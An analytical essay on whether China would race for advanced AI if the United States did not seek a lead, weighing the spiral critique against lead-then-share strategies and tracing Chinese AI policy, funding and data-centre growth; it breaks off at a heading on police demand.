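# Would China race for advanced AI if the United States were not seeking a lead?

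## What the question asks and how an answer could be tested

The United States and China lead the world in developing artificial intelligence, and many American officials and executives say the two countries are in a race. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* (2026) dates American fears of losing it to 2017, when China's State Council published its plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. Washington has since concentrated on compute, the processing power used to train and run AI models, which comes mainly from specialised chips. In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment through export controls, which are government rules that forbid the sale of listed technologies to foreign buyers or require a licence for it. The Commerce Department also keeps the Entity List, which names foreign organisations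 that nobody may sell controlled goods to without a licence.

People disagree about whether such measures hold back a country that would race anyway or give it a reason to start. The answer bears on whether America can slow its own AI development. In *How China Thinks About AI*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) describes an argument he often hears from people who worry about AI safety: America must slow down before it builds a machine that escapes human control, it cannot slow down unless China does, China won't, and so America can't. The claim that China won't slow down is empirical, and Thompson says many well-informed people have relied on it after telling him they were no experts on China.

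### The case for a lead, and the objection

In a lead-then-share strategy, one country or coalition first secures an AI lead, then uses it to offer others benefits or a settlement. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave a widely read version in 2024 in *The free world must prevail*, part of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He argues that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, could be as decisive as the American-led coalition's technological edge over Iraq in 1991. A two-month lead, he thinks, would leave no margin for safety, because each side would rush through the most dangerous stage for fear of the other. A two-year lead would let the leader spend some of that time making its systems controllable. Once it was clear that the United States would win, it would offer China non-interference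 and a share of the peaceful benefits in return for a regime of non-proliferation and safety norms. He considers an earlier treaty fanciful because either side could break out of it too easily.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, described a similar "entente" the same year in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. Allied democracies would scale up fast and deny their rivals the key chips. In Transformer's summary, authoritarian countries would then have to choose between becoming liberal democracies, with access to AI's economic benefits, and facing a superior AI-enhanced military. That is a harsher offer than Aschenbrenner's, which leaves the Chinese government in place. Amodei also hoped for an "eternal 1991". The Soviet Communist Party fell that year, so the phrase is unlikely to reassure the Chinese one. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025) point out in *The three main doctrines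 on the future of AI* that people who hold such views seldom predict with confidence that the democracies will win, and instead present the attempt as the best available chance.

The spiral critique is the objection that seeking a lead frightens rivals into racing, leaving both sides less safe. In *An AI race for strategic advantage*, Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2018) distinguished the risks of race rhetoric from those of an actual race. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh later concluded in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* that the story of a China racing to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that a state that races may convince its opponent that mutual restraint is no longer possible and that only racing will save it from domination. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches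 capable humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.) The belief that the other side will race could then become self-fulfilling. Palladium's *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* makes the same complaint about the American industry's lobbying.

In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) describe three risks of a race: the United States could lose it, it could set off a war, or both countries could lose control of what they build. They think China does not evidently seem to be racing to superintelligence but could be provoked into doing so.

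The two are compatible, but if Washington's race talk and chip controls provoke China, we need to explain why years of both have not already made it race. One possible explanation is that America has not raced consistently either. Rendall and colleagues themselves cite its repeated loosening of the chip controls. Another is that Chinese leaders have not thought AGI close enough to panic about. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke reported in The Wire China in 2025 that most of Beijing's influential policy advisers did not regard it as imminent. On either explanation, China's reaction so far is a poor guide to its reaction later, which makes the critique harder to test.

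Like the critics, Aschenbrenner thought in 2024 that the Chinese leadership had yet to "wake up" to AGI. He expected this to change because of leaps in capability, rapidly growing revenues and trillion-dollar computing clusters, whereas the critics expect it to change because of American hostility. If he is right, a friendlier US government would make little difference as long as the same commercial boom took place.

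### Which race, and which American policy?

"Race" can refer to three different competitions, and the answer may not be the same for each.

Competition for industrial and technological leadership is about better products, more productive factories and larger markets. It may not strictly be a race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum write that a race needs a defined goal state, and that nobody speaks of a GDP race. China's industrial and technological ambitions predate the American restrictions on AI, as the 2017 plan shows, so most of this effort would probably continue without those restrictions.

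A race for AGI has something like a finish line if one believes that the first country to build it could dominate the rest. Experts disagree about whether Chinese companies and the state are pursuing AGI. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke thought in 2025 that China was not racing for it, but Thompson found a year later that experts were becoming less certain on the point. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the case for an American sprint assumes that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage and that states put survival first. If both assumptions hold, they say, the sprint itself becomes extremely dangerous, with war between great powers among the risks. A China that fitted those assumptions could hardly ignore an American sprint, but it might well start its own without any prompting.

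China's military AI work is probably more of a reaction to the United States than its commercial AI work is, because armed forces plan against particular opponents and China's most formidable opponent is the American military. But the dispute over Taiwan is much older than the current AI boom, and a change in American AI policy would not end it.

AI Impacts, a research group, draws a distinction that applies to all three: many people may be building AI very fast without being in a game where speed best serves each player's own interests. Fast Chinese progress would not by itself show that China's incentives require it, or that those incentives come from Washington.

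"Not seeking a lead" also needs defining. It could mean that Washington dropped the rhetoric, lifted the controls, gave up military AI programmes aimed at China, or made its own companies slow down. Only the last would directly remove the example of American firms racing each other for profit. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes a US policy of both helping American companies to pursue AGI and slowing China's progress, and a government could abandon either part and keep the other. Relaxing controls can also be a way of seeking a lead. David Sacks, as Donald Trump's AI adviser, favoured selling chips abroad because he defined victory as a world that "runs on the American technology stack", according to Transformer. Chinese planners who read that may want domestic chips even more.

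### Fear, aggression and ambition

The political scientist Robert Jervis described the underlying disagreement in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976). In his spiral model, both states mainly want security. Each arms to protect itself, but its weapons threaten the other. Each also thinks its own peaceful intentions are so obvious that it sees the rival's arming as proof of malice. The remedy is restraint and reassurance. In his deterrence model, the rival wants to expand and is looking for weakness, so it treats concessions as an invitation and only visible strength and resolve will stop it. Using the wrong remedy makes the situation worse, because standing firm turns a frightened rival into an enemy and conciliation encourages an expansionist one. The error is hard to correct because frightened and aggressive states may both respond to pressure by building more,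 so the government applying the pressure can take the response as confirmation of whatever it already believed.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use payoffs to set out a related dispute. On the view they attribute to advocates of racing, a country gets 4 if it races alone, 3 if neither races, 2 if both do and 0 if only its rival does. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Racing is better whatever the other side chooses, so American restraint would not change China's decision. Once they allow for the dangers of a race and the doubtful benefits of winning, they lower the payoff for racing alone to 3 and for a mutual race to 1. Racing is then better only against a rival that races. Against a restrained rival the two choices tie, so racing still never does worse, but a Chinese government with these payoffs and full confidence in American restraint would have no positive reason to race. They put little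 weight on the exact numbers, and they are surer that racing changes the incentives a rival perceives than that it changes the real ones.

All this concerns how China responds to America. China may also want AI for reasons that have nothing to do with America, and a much older piece of mathematics has a place for them. Lewis Fry Richardson, an English meteorologist and Quaker, wrote down a simple equation for arms races and compared it with the military budgets of the European powers before 1914. With China as the country under study, it is

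dx/dt = ky − ax + g

Here x is China's effort, y is America's, and dx/dt is how fast China's effort is changing. The constant k measures how strongly China reacts to each unit of American effort. The constant a measures how strongly cost holds China's effort back, and this drag grows as the effort grows. The last term, g, is the ambition China would have whatever the United States did. It produces the baseline drive, and ky produces the reactive part of the effort.

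China's effort stops changing when dx/dt is zero, which happens at x = (ky + g)/a. If America's effort follows an equation with the same constants and k is smaller than a, both efforts settle at g/(a − k). If k is at least as large as a and g is positive, both efforts grow without limit, which is the most alarming form of the spiral critique.

When a = 1, a reactive China and a self-driven China can make the same effort. In the reactive case, k = 0.5 and g = 1, so both sides settle at 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2. In the self-driven case, k = 0.1 and g = 1.8, so both sides settle at 1.8/(1 − 0.1) = 2. An observer would see identical efforts and could tell the cases apart only if something moved America's effort and held it at a new level.

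| | China's effort when America's is 2 | When America's is 0 | When America's is 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactive China (k = 0.5, g = 1) | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Self-driven China (k = 0.1, g = 1.8) | 2 | 1.8 | 2.2 |

If American effort stopped, the reactive China would cut its own effort by half and the self-driven China by a tenth. Observed effort alone cannot settle the question, because a Chinese budget or a count of Chinese data centres is compatible with both rows of the table.

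The right-hand column bears on the lead-then-share strategy. When America doubles its effort to 4, it gains a lead of 1.8 over the self-driven China and 1 over the reactive one. So a lead can grow even when pursuing it speeds up the rival. The critics can still make their case by showing that China's extra speed would reduce safety more than the smaller lead could improve it, even if China would not cancel out every American gain.

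Export controls are harder to fit into the equation because they can change two terms at once. They raise a by making compute scarce, and they may also raise ambition or reaction by alarming Beijing. In the case of the reactive China with America fixed at 2, if controls raise a from 1 to 1.25, China's effort falls from 2 to 1.6. If the alarm they cause also adds 0.5 to the numerator, effort returns to 2, and someone who looked only at the total would wrongly conclude that the controls had no effect.

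The numbers are illustrative. Richardson could use military budgets, but no single figure captures an AI effort, which is spread over private investment, state subsidy, chips and people. The baseline drive, g, can also change. A chip factory that exists because of American controls will still have owners, employees and political patrons after the controls end, so what began as a reaction can become part of g.

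### Evidence that could separate the two cases

Timing is the easiest thing to check. An American measure cannot have caused a Chinese programme that came before it, unless Beijing saw the measure coming. It is much less safe to infer that a measure caused a programme because the programme came after it. The American export controls of October 2022 came one month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so a surge of Chinese investment in 2023 has at least two possible causes, and ChatGPT's release would have had an effect under any American policy.

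Comparison groups help with that difficulty. If American restrictions drive Chinese effort, then effort should have risen more in restricted technologies than in similar unrestricted ones, and more at firms on the Entity List than at comparable firms off it. Governments on good terms with Washington also fund domestic AI, and their spending gives some idea of what a state does without American pressure. All of these comparisons are imperfect. Washington targets firms and technologies because they are important, and Beijing might well have favoured the same ones anyway.

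A policy reversal comes closest to the experiment in the table. The United States has tightened its chip controls and then partly relaxed them, for example by allowing sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China under certain conditions, as Rendall and colleagues note. If fear of being cut off drives China's effort to make its own chips, renewed supply ought to weaken that effort, but the change would take time to show. If time in the equation is measured in years and American effort drops from 2 to 0, the reactive China's effort falls only to about 1.37 after twelve months, on its way to 1. Beijing may also expect the next administration to restore the controls. In that case it will continue as if they were still in place, and a reactive China will look self-driven.

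The last kind of evidence is choices that slow China's AI development. These can be costly signals, meaning actions or statements that an actor with different intentions would have to sacrifice a lot to imitate. A government sprinting towards AGI would be reluctant to hold back models for political review, impose safety rules that delay releases, or turn away foreign chips that its own companies want to buy. If Beijing does these things anyway, that is better evidence about its priorities than a speech in favour of cooperation, which it could easily give even if it were racing. How to read this evidence still depends on which race is meant. Refusing foreign chips slows a sprint to AGI this year, but a country may also do it to lead the chip industry ten years from now.

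## China's technology ambitions before the US restrictions on AI

Mao Zedong promised in 1957 to overtake Britain and catch up with the United States, but his political campaigns persecuted scientists and, from 1966, closed the universities. Deng Xiaoping reversed course after 1978 and made science and technology central to his programme to modernise agriculture, industry and defence. *Shooting the Suns* (Bequelin, 2026) traces China's present attitude to AI back to that decision and to an older belief that technology had rescued the country from foreign aggression.

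Washington did not put leading Chinese AI companies, such as SenseTime and Megvii, on the Entity List until October 2019, and the chip controls came three years later. Anything China had set out to do before the 2019 listings therefore looks like something it would have pursued even if the United States were not seeking a lead. But the United States could influence China without restricting it, so the early dates do not prove this.

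### From the 863 Program to Made in China 2025

The 863 Program takes its name from March 1986, when four senior scientists wrote to Deng Xiaoping urging him not to let China fall behind in high technology. They were alarmed by Ronald Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan to shoot down missiles partly from space, and by Eureka, a European research programme. Deng agreed within days. The programme funded applied research in fields including computing and automation. In *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead*, Triolo and Goodrich (2018) credit it and a later basic research programme with progress on some of the technologies underlying AI.

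In 2006 the State Council issued a science and technology plan running to 2020 that called for "indigenous innovation". China was assembling goods whose most valuable parts and patents belonged to foreign companies, and the planners wanted to cut its dependence on foreign technology to below 30% and raise research spending to 2.5% of GDP. One of the plan's large state projects covered core electronics, high-end chips and basic software. In 2017 the State Council said that project should support AI hardware and software.

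Security became a more urgent motive in 2013, when Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency, disclosed that the agency had been spying on Chinese networks. Xi Jinping took personal charge of a new leading group on cybersecurity in February 2014, and in May the government's procurement office excluded Windows 8 from official computers. China was reacting to American espionage rather than to anything Washington had done about AI. Chinese officials had also worried about security before Snowden's disclosures, but had been lax about it. Creemers, Triolo and colleagues (2017), in *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI*, note that China had long condoned the widespread use of unlicensed copies of Windows, which did not receive security updates.

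In June 2014 the State Council published guidelines calling for the main parts of China's chip industry to reach advanced international levels by 2030, and a state investment fund followed within months. China was by then spending more on imported chips than on imported crude oil. It therefore had a commercial reason to make its own chips as well as a security one, and the timing of the policy does not show which mattered more.

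Made in China 2025, issued in May 2015, extended the policy to ten industries, from information technology to aerospace. It borrowed heavily from Germany's "Industry 4.0" programme. Domestic suppliers were to provide 40% of core components and basic materials by 2020 and 70% by 2025. Foreign commentators often misquote the 70% figure as a target for chips alone. The plan came out a month after news that Washington had blocked Intel from supplying chips for a Chinese supercomputer, but officials had started drafting it well before then. The plan's effect on American policy is clearer, because when the Trump administration imposed tariffs in 2018, it aimed them at the industries the plan was meant to promote.

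Long before the US controls on AI, China had an established policy of indigenization, which means replacing foreign technology with technology designed and made domestically. But Chinese companies could still buy better foreign chips, and generally did.

### What the 2017 plan contains

The State Council released the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan on 20 July 2017. The plan sets targets in three stages (DigiChina, *Full Translation*, 2017).

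| Year | Technological goal | Core AI industry (yuan) | Related industries (yuan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | In step with globally advanced levels | 150 billion | 1 trillion |
| 2025 | Some technologies and applications world-leading | 400 billion | 5 trillion |
| 2030 | World-leading overall; the world's primary AI innovation centre | 1 trillion | 10 trillion |

The Council on Foreign Relations estimated that China's AI industry was worth about 10 billion yuan when the plan came out. To reach 150 billion by 2020, it would have had to grow fifteenfold in three years. The later targets imply growth of about 22% a year to 2025 and 20% a year to 2030, which is fast but not extraordinary for a young industry. All three targets measure sales, so a country could meet them without coming close to AGI.

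Some of the plan's language is openly competitive. The State Council set out to build a "first-mover advantage", a phrase that appears in both the opening paragraph and the basic principles. It called AI "a new focus of international competition" and told officials to seize the strategic initiative. It referred to China's rivals as "the world's major developed countries", without naming the United States, and said they were already treating AI as a way to strengthen their competitiveness and protect their security.

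Most of the document deals with domestic matters. Its list of tasks covers smart fisheries, parcel sorting, surgical robots, court records and care for the elderly, and the State Council presented AI as a way to cope with an ageing population, environmental limits and slowing growth. Creemers and colleagues, who helped translate it, thought China was focused squarely on these domestic problems. The ageing population, at least, would have been a problem even if the US government had been friendlier.

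The State Council also wanted to use AI for domestic security. AI was to help the authorities detect "group cognition and psychological changes" in time to preserve social stability, and the technologies to develop included video analysis, biometric identification and police products. These aims come from the Communist Party's concern with its own population.

The military aims are more likely to depend on what America does. The plan mentions national defence throughout, but only one of its six groups of tasks deals with it directly, in a single paragraph. That paragraph calls for universities, companies and the arms industry to share AI research, and lists command decisions, war-gaming and defence equipment as uses. The plan gives no military budget or dates for particular weapons, so it is a poor source on how much of China's military AI effort was a response to the Pentagon.

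The State Council also admitted that China lagged in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips. Its remedies included recruiting scientists from abroad, buying foreign companies and inviting foreign firms to open research centres in China. Officials would probably not have relied on these methods if they had expected to be cut off from American technology. Creemers and colleagues foresaw trouble, however, because Washington was already debating stricter screening of Chinese investment in Silicon Valley.

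### What foreign readers made of it

The plan alarmed many Americans, some of whom misread it. In *China's Artificial Intelligence Strategy Poses a Credible Threat to U.S. Tech Leadership* (December 2017), Gregory Allen of the Center for a New American Security wrote that China had announced it would lead the world in AI technology by 2025. The State Council had set 2030 as the date for overall leadership and expected only some technologies and applications to lead by 2025.

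Lis Siegel, a doctoral researcher at Oxford, described two further problems to the podcast Computer Says Maybe in 2026. Chinese has no articles, so a reader has to guess whether the State Council wanted China to be "the" primary centre of AI innovation or "a" primary centre. Siegel does not think the wording settles it. The adjective, *zhuyao*, is also ambiguous because it can mean "main" or "major". The weaker reading does not imply that there can be only one winner, but it keeps most of the ambition, because the same passage calls for world-leading theories, technologies and applications.

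It is also unclear whether the plan refers to AGI. In a list of eight areas of basic theory, it mentions research on what DigiChina translated as "common AI". The Chinese term, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, is also the usual term for artificial general intelligence. In the Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*, Johnson (2025) thinks official interest in AGI began here and has continued since. Siegel, drawing on an article by Carson Elmgren, thinks the term referred to mathematical research on general-purpose models. She also reports the objection that a government that had adopted AGI as a goal would be unlikely to bury it in a list of research topics. The term is ambiguous enough that Johnson could be right about what the drafters meant, but even then, one phrase in a long list would be very weak evidence of a race for AGI.

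Siegel thinks readings like these did harm. In her account, Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, had not rated China's prospects highly, but after the plan he began to warn forcefully that China was winning. He later chaired a national commission on AI and security, which helped spread the language of a race through Washington. If she is right, the spiral began when Americans reacted to a document that the Chinese government had written while seeing itself as the underdog. Jervis's spiral model predicts this kind of mistake, in which each side reads the other's effort to catch up as a bid for dominance.

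### Slogans, ministries and provinces

Several specialists doubted that the plan described what the Chinese state would actually do. Creemers called it "not a moonshot" and compared it to a child's list for Santa, with little indication of how to get the items on it other than by spending money. He thought drafters had included some phrases only to soothe rival parts of the bureaucracy. The Ministry of Science and Technology, whose influence was waning, stood to gain a new coordinating office from the plan. Triolo and Goodrich recalled that earlier national drives for the "internet of things" and "big data" appeared to have petered out, and argued that the government was taking advantage of a surge in private investment by Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu. Even so, Creemers wrote that officials had spent real political capital on the plan and would spend a lot of money carrying it out.

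The political scientist Jinghan Zeng (2020), in *China's Artificial Intelligence Innovation*, makes the most thorough case against taking the plan at face value. He treats "develop AI" as a political slogan. Leaders in Beijing keep such slogans vague so that provinces, ministries and companies can each find something in them to pursue, and those bodies then use the slogan to compete for money and promotion. To outsiders, this competition looks like a coordinated national effort.

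Zeng reports that fourteen provinces had issued 20 AI plans in 2015 and 2016, before the national plan existed, and that all fourteen issued more afterwards, often by relabelling old ones. When eleven provinces published targets for their core AI industries in 2020, Zeng found that the targets totalled 344 billion yuan, more than twice the national figure of 150 billion. Shanghai's target alone was 100 billion. Zeng cites one estimate that the whole industry was worth only 57 billion in 2019. He also cites a Deloitte report that found at least 90% of China's self-described AI companies were not really AI companies, and that some used the label to obtain subsidies.

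In MacroPolo's *How China's Massive AI Plan Actually Works* (2018), Matt Sheehan also calls the document a wish list, but he thinks wish lists can work. Local officials win promotion by standing out, so they look through the list for anything they can build. One development zone in Nanjing put 8 billion yuan into an AI investment fund. He expected a lot of waste, but thought the projects would advance roughly the same goals.

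Sheehan makes an exception for chips and military technology, which Beijing directed much more closely. In December 2017, almost five years before the export controls of October 2022, the industry ministry published an action plan with precise targets for AI chips (DigiChina, *Translation*, 2018). Chinese designers were to produce a data-centre chip by 2020 that could perform 128 trillion operations a second. That was about the peak speed of the best Nvidia chip on sale when the targets were set, but the Chinese chip was to use less than half as much power per operation. Some Chinese effort to replace Nvidia would therefore have existed without the controls.

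Zeng wants to calm American fears, and his evidence does undermine the idea of a single Chinese master plan. It gives much less support to the spiral critique. He argues that provinces and companies wanted AI for economic reasons and paid little attention to geopolitics. If so, American hostility did not motivate them. His argument therefore weakens the claim that China was racing strategically, but strengthens the claim that Chinese industry would have kept investing in AI even if the United States had shown restraint.

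Zeng conceded in the same article that Xi saw AI as a way to gain the initiative in global technological competition. His account may also be out of date. He later argued, in *Securitization of Artificial Intelligence in China*, that the central government was presenting AI as a security matter to mobilise the rest of the country, and that tension with other great powers encouraged this. *China's AI Development Trajectory* (Bartley, 2025) describes a shift from fragmented authority towards firmer central control. China's AI effort could have gone from loose and commercially driven in 2017 to more centralised by 2025, and American pressure is one plausible reason.

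### American achievement and American hostility

In March 2016 Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at Go, a board game invented in ancient China. More than 280 million people in China watched. Two government insiders called the match a "Sputnik moment" for Chinese AI, according to *The Chinese Approach to Artificial Intelligence* (2021). In May 2017 AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, the leading Chinese player, at a tournament in China. The State Council issued its AI plan two months later.

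The Obama administration had published three reports on AI, including a national research strategy in October 2016. Paul Scharre lists them in his preface to Kania's *Battlefield Singularity* (2017), just before discussing the Chinese plan. The order of events does not prove that the reports led to the plan. But the State Council's remark that developed countries were stepping up their AI strategies fits the reports well, and the plan's drafters had probably read them.

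This evidence suggests that even the 2017 plan was partly a reaction to the United States. AlphaGo cannot fully explain the plan, since Zeng counts eleven provincial AI plans in 2015, before the match. His count may be too high, because one of the early AI policies he cites is a Guangdong plan for "intelligent manufacturing". The match probably moved AI to the top of the national agenda when it had previously interested only some provinces and ministries.

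DeepMind, however, was based in London, and nobody there was threatening China. The spiral critique depends on China racing because it fears American intentions, which is different from racing because it has seen something impressive. South Korea gives an idea of how far admiration and embarrassment alone can push a government. Gabriele de Seta notes that the match also spurred the South Korean government to invest a trillion won in AI research, then worth about $850 million, even though South Korea is an American ally and had no reason to fear an attack from AlphaGo's owners.

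The earlier programmes can be sorted in the same way.

| Chinese policy | Main foreign stimulus | Would a friendlier Washington have removed it? |
|---|---|---|
| 863 Program (1986) | American missile defence plan; Europe's Eureka | Probably not |
| 2006 science plan | Foreign hold on core technology and patents | No |
| Cybersecurity measures (2014) | American espionage | Yes, if the spying had stopped |
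| Chip guidelines (2014) | Cost and insecurity of imported chips | In part |
| Made in China 2025 (2015) | German industrial policy; reliance on imported parts | Mostly not |
| 2017 AI plan | AlphaGo; other countries' AI strategies | Mostly not |

The 863 Program is the most instructive of these. It began in 1986, after Chinese scientists concluded that they had to respond to Reagan's missile defences, even though that military project was aimed at the Soviet Union and relations between Washington and Beijing were good enough for the United States to be selling China arms.

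The two kinds of reaction call for different American policies. Lifting export controls or dropping the talk of a race might calm a China that reacts to American hostility, but it would not affect a reaction to American achievements, which would fade only if American companies stopped producing them. AlphaGo is therefore weak evidence for the spiral critique but fairly good evidence for a claim people often confuse with it, that China would slow down if America did. It also poses a problem for a lead-then-share strategy, because a country that pulled visibly ahead in AI to negotiate from strength would give its rival another achievement to react to.

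China's response to AlphaGo is hard to separate from its response to the United States, because an achievement looks more threatening when a rival owns it. The State Council discussed AI competition and national security in the same paragraph, and Scharre observes that American leaders had already signalled that AI was a major part of their plan to restore US military dominance. Some of China's apparent response to AlphaGo may therefore have been a response to US military plans. The South Korean comparison suggests that some kind of Chinese AI programme would have followed AlphaGo anyway, but it cannot show how large that programme would have been.

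These early documents support the claim that China would race for industrial and technological leadership whether or not the United States sought a lead. They do not support the same claim about AGI or military AI, since they contain only one ambiguous phrase about AGI and one paragraph, with no budget, about military AI. Their industrial plans also assumed that China would keep hiring, buying and learning abroad. If the United States had not restricted this access, China would probably have pursued much the same AI industry with more foreign technology, and Chinese chip designers would have had to compete with Nvidia for customers.

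## Domestic reasons for Chinese investment in AI

Chinese leaders hope AI will allow fewer workers to produce much more, which they would need even if no other country were developing AI. China's economy grew by 5% in 2025 and its output per worker by 6.1%, according to the 15th Five-Year Plan, the government's programme for 2026 to 2030 (available in English as EUCLERA's *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*). These figures imply that the number of people at work fell by about 1%. The planners want output per worker to keep growing faster than the economy, so they presumably expect the workforce to go on shrinking. They also want GDP per person to reach twice its 2020 level by 2035.

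### Growth with fewer workers

In 2023, Xi introduced the slogan "new quality productive forces" for the growth he wants, which comes from better technology rather than more labour, factories and property. The slogan builds on Deng's idea, which Bequelin describes, that technology is itself a productive force.

AI Plus is the main programme for putting the slogan into practice. In guidelines published in August 2025, the State Council (2025) told every province and ministry to bring AI into science, industry, consumption, public welfare, governance and international cooperation. The guidelines call for the "penetration" of smart devices and AI agents to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. These targets cover only devices and agents, although American Affairs' *National Orchestration and Provincial Competition* describes them as the degree to which AI will be integrated into the six fields.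 The devices include phones, cars and home appliances, so China could get a long way towards 90% just through people replacing their old phones. In *China’s next five-year bet on AI*, Rebecca Arcesati of the German think tank MERICS treats the targets as aspirations, which Beijing uses to show officials and companies where it wants them to put their effort.

Premier Li Qiang announced the AI Plus initiative in March 2024, before the White House published its AI Action Plan, and the name echoes an "Internet Plus" plan from 2015. The guidelines came out a month after the American plan and could look like a reply to it, but American Affairs points out that they never mention America or competition.

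Readers of the Five-Year Plan disagree about how much it emphasizes AI. American Affairs counts more than fifty mentions of AI, nearly five times as many as in the 2021 plan, while Caixin's commentary *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026) calls the government's tone "remarkably subdued". Both descriptions are fair. The planners want AI in crop breeding, power grids, tutoring and village clinics, and robots in jobs that employers struggle to fill. They are much more cautious about frontier AI. They promise only feasibility studies for very large computing clusters, which American companies were already building, and give "exploring pathways towards general AI" half a sentence.

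The plan also suggests that American pressure did not persuade Beijing to spend far more on research overall. According to DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), it is the first five-year plan since the United States and its partners restricted China's access to advanced chips. Its target is for national research spending to grow by more than 7% a year, the same as in the 2021 plan. Beijing would probably have raised this target if the controls had led it to spend far more. The evidence is weak, because 7% is only a minimum (spending grew by 9.1% in 2025) and Beijing could move money towards chips without changing the total.

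China's economic goals also give Beijing reasons to hold back. Its planners admit that the country has "strong supply and weak demand", and AI in factories adds to supply. They also want to keep urban unemployment below 5.5%, and the State Council has told officials to assess AI's risks to jobs and steer innovation towards creating them. Reaching AGI first is therefore not the government's only concern.

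The desire for economic growth therefore gives China a reason to compete for industrial and technological leadership, but little reason to race for AGI unless its leaders come to believe that AGI is close. Nearly all of this desire would remain if the United States were not seeking a lead, and AI adoption might even speed up if Chinese companies could buy better chips more cheaply.

### How local officials turn a slogan into spending

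Provincial and city governments do much of the spending, and their officials still compete for promotion by building whatever Beijing favours, as Sheehan described after the 2017 plan. Since late 2023, for example, many cities have issued vouchers that pay part of an AI company's bill for computing power. American Affairs reports that the vouchers typically cover 30% to 60% of the cost and that cities can compete by offering more generous terms. A standard voucher is worth $140,000 to $200,000, but Hangzhou has offered up to $1.1 million. Hangzhou also pays companies 1 million yuan for making a model open and 5 million yuan for products used in manufacturing and heavy industry.

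Local governments also buy stakes in companies through guidance funds, which combine public money with capital from state firms, banks and private investors. *The Promise and Pitfalls of Government Guidance Funds in China* (Wei, Ang and Jia) dates these funds to 2005. *The Rise of Government Venture Capital in China* (Cheng, Xu and Yang, 2026) finds that this kind of investment began to grow rapidly in 2014 and links the growth to a reform of China's Budget Law.

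*Government as Venture Capitalists in AI* (Beraja, Peng and colleagues, 2024) traces the money of 1,863 funds through up to four layers of intermediaries. The funds invested $912 billion in the decade to mid-2023, and 23% of it, or about $210 billion, went to AI companies. The AI figure is probably too high, because the paper identifies AI companies from business registrations, and 1.4 million Chinese firms fit the description. Zeng's evidence on subsidies suggests that many firms have reason to exaggerate their connection to AI.

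Private venture capital funds put 21% of their money into AI, so officials were hardly more interested in it than private investors were. But private investors may have been following the state. Of the AI companies that received both kinds of money, 71% got government money first, according to SCCEI's *Government Venture Capital and AI Development in China*, a summary from Stanford University. Government and private funds differ more in where they invest. Private funds concentrate on the rich coast, while government funds are spread more evenly and make up a larger share of AI investment in poorer regions. Many government funds are instructed to invest locally, which makes sense if the aim is regional development but is a poor way to win a race for AGI.

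The timing also suggests that American pressure was not the main reason for these funds. Local governments set up an average of 238 a year from 2013 to 2018. The average fell to 115 from 2019, the year the United States put leading Chinese AI companies on the Entity List. Beraja and colleagues attribute the fall to a weaker economy and tighter rules. These figures don't measure how much money the funds had, though, and Beijing was expanding its central chip fund over the same period.

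The same incentives have spread computing centres across the country. *Backlash vs boom* (Chen, 2026) describes a nationwide scramble for data centres in which some towns and counties have beaten major cities to new investment. By June 2026 China had more than 500 AI computing centres in use and nearly 400 more planned or under construction, according to *全国500座智算中心* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu. It cites an industry estimate that the centres in use run at about 30% of capacity on average. A government research institute found a similar rate for 2025, when customers used 1.4 billion of the 3.8 billion hours of AI chip time that the country's centres supplied.

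Meanwhile, the head of Alibaba told investors that the company's cloud servers had almost no idle chips. Huxiu attributes the contrast to how local governments measure success. They set targets for money invested, racks installed and theoretical computing power, while companies care about how much each hour of chip time costs and whether anyone will pay for it. An official can therefore meet every target with a data centre that nobody uses, so counting Chinese data centres greatly overstates how hard China is racing.

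In July 2025, Xi complained that local officials always proposed the same few things: AI, computing power and new-energy vehicles. "Should every province in the country be developing industries in these areas?" he asked. Bloomberg Law's *Xi Questions Local Officials on EV, AI Plans in Rare Rebuke* (2025) connects his remarks to worries about deflation and trade tensions. Leaders who thought they were in an all-out race would be less likely to tell provinces to stop building computing centres. Six weeks later, however, the State Council sent AI Plus to every province, and the hundreds of projects still in progress in 2026 suggest that the warning had a limited effect. TechRadar's *Like with EVs, China could flood its domestic market* also describes Beijing's plan for a national system to sell spare computing capacity.

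This local competition mostly contributes to the industrial race, because half-empty centres scattered across hundreds of cities are of little use for training a frontier model. The competition would also continue if the United States held back, because the officials are competing with each other. Spending that favours Chinese chips is the exception. Beijing's city government refunds 40% of the cost of computing on domestic chips but 30% on foreign ones, and part of that gap is probably a reaction to American controls.

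But local competition amplifies whatever the central government chooses. AI ranks only fourteenth in a count, cited by Huxiu, of industries in the cities' own five-year plans. It appears in 119 plans, compared with 257 for drones and other low-altitude aviation and 212 for new materials. If Beijing lost interest in AI, local officials would soon find something else to build. If Beijing promoted AI because it was afraid of America, the same officials would respond with hundreds of AI projects. In Richardson's equation, local competition can therefore increase both China's own ambition, g, and its sensitivity to American effort, k.

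### Police demand for AI

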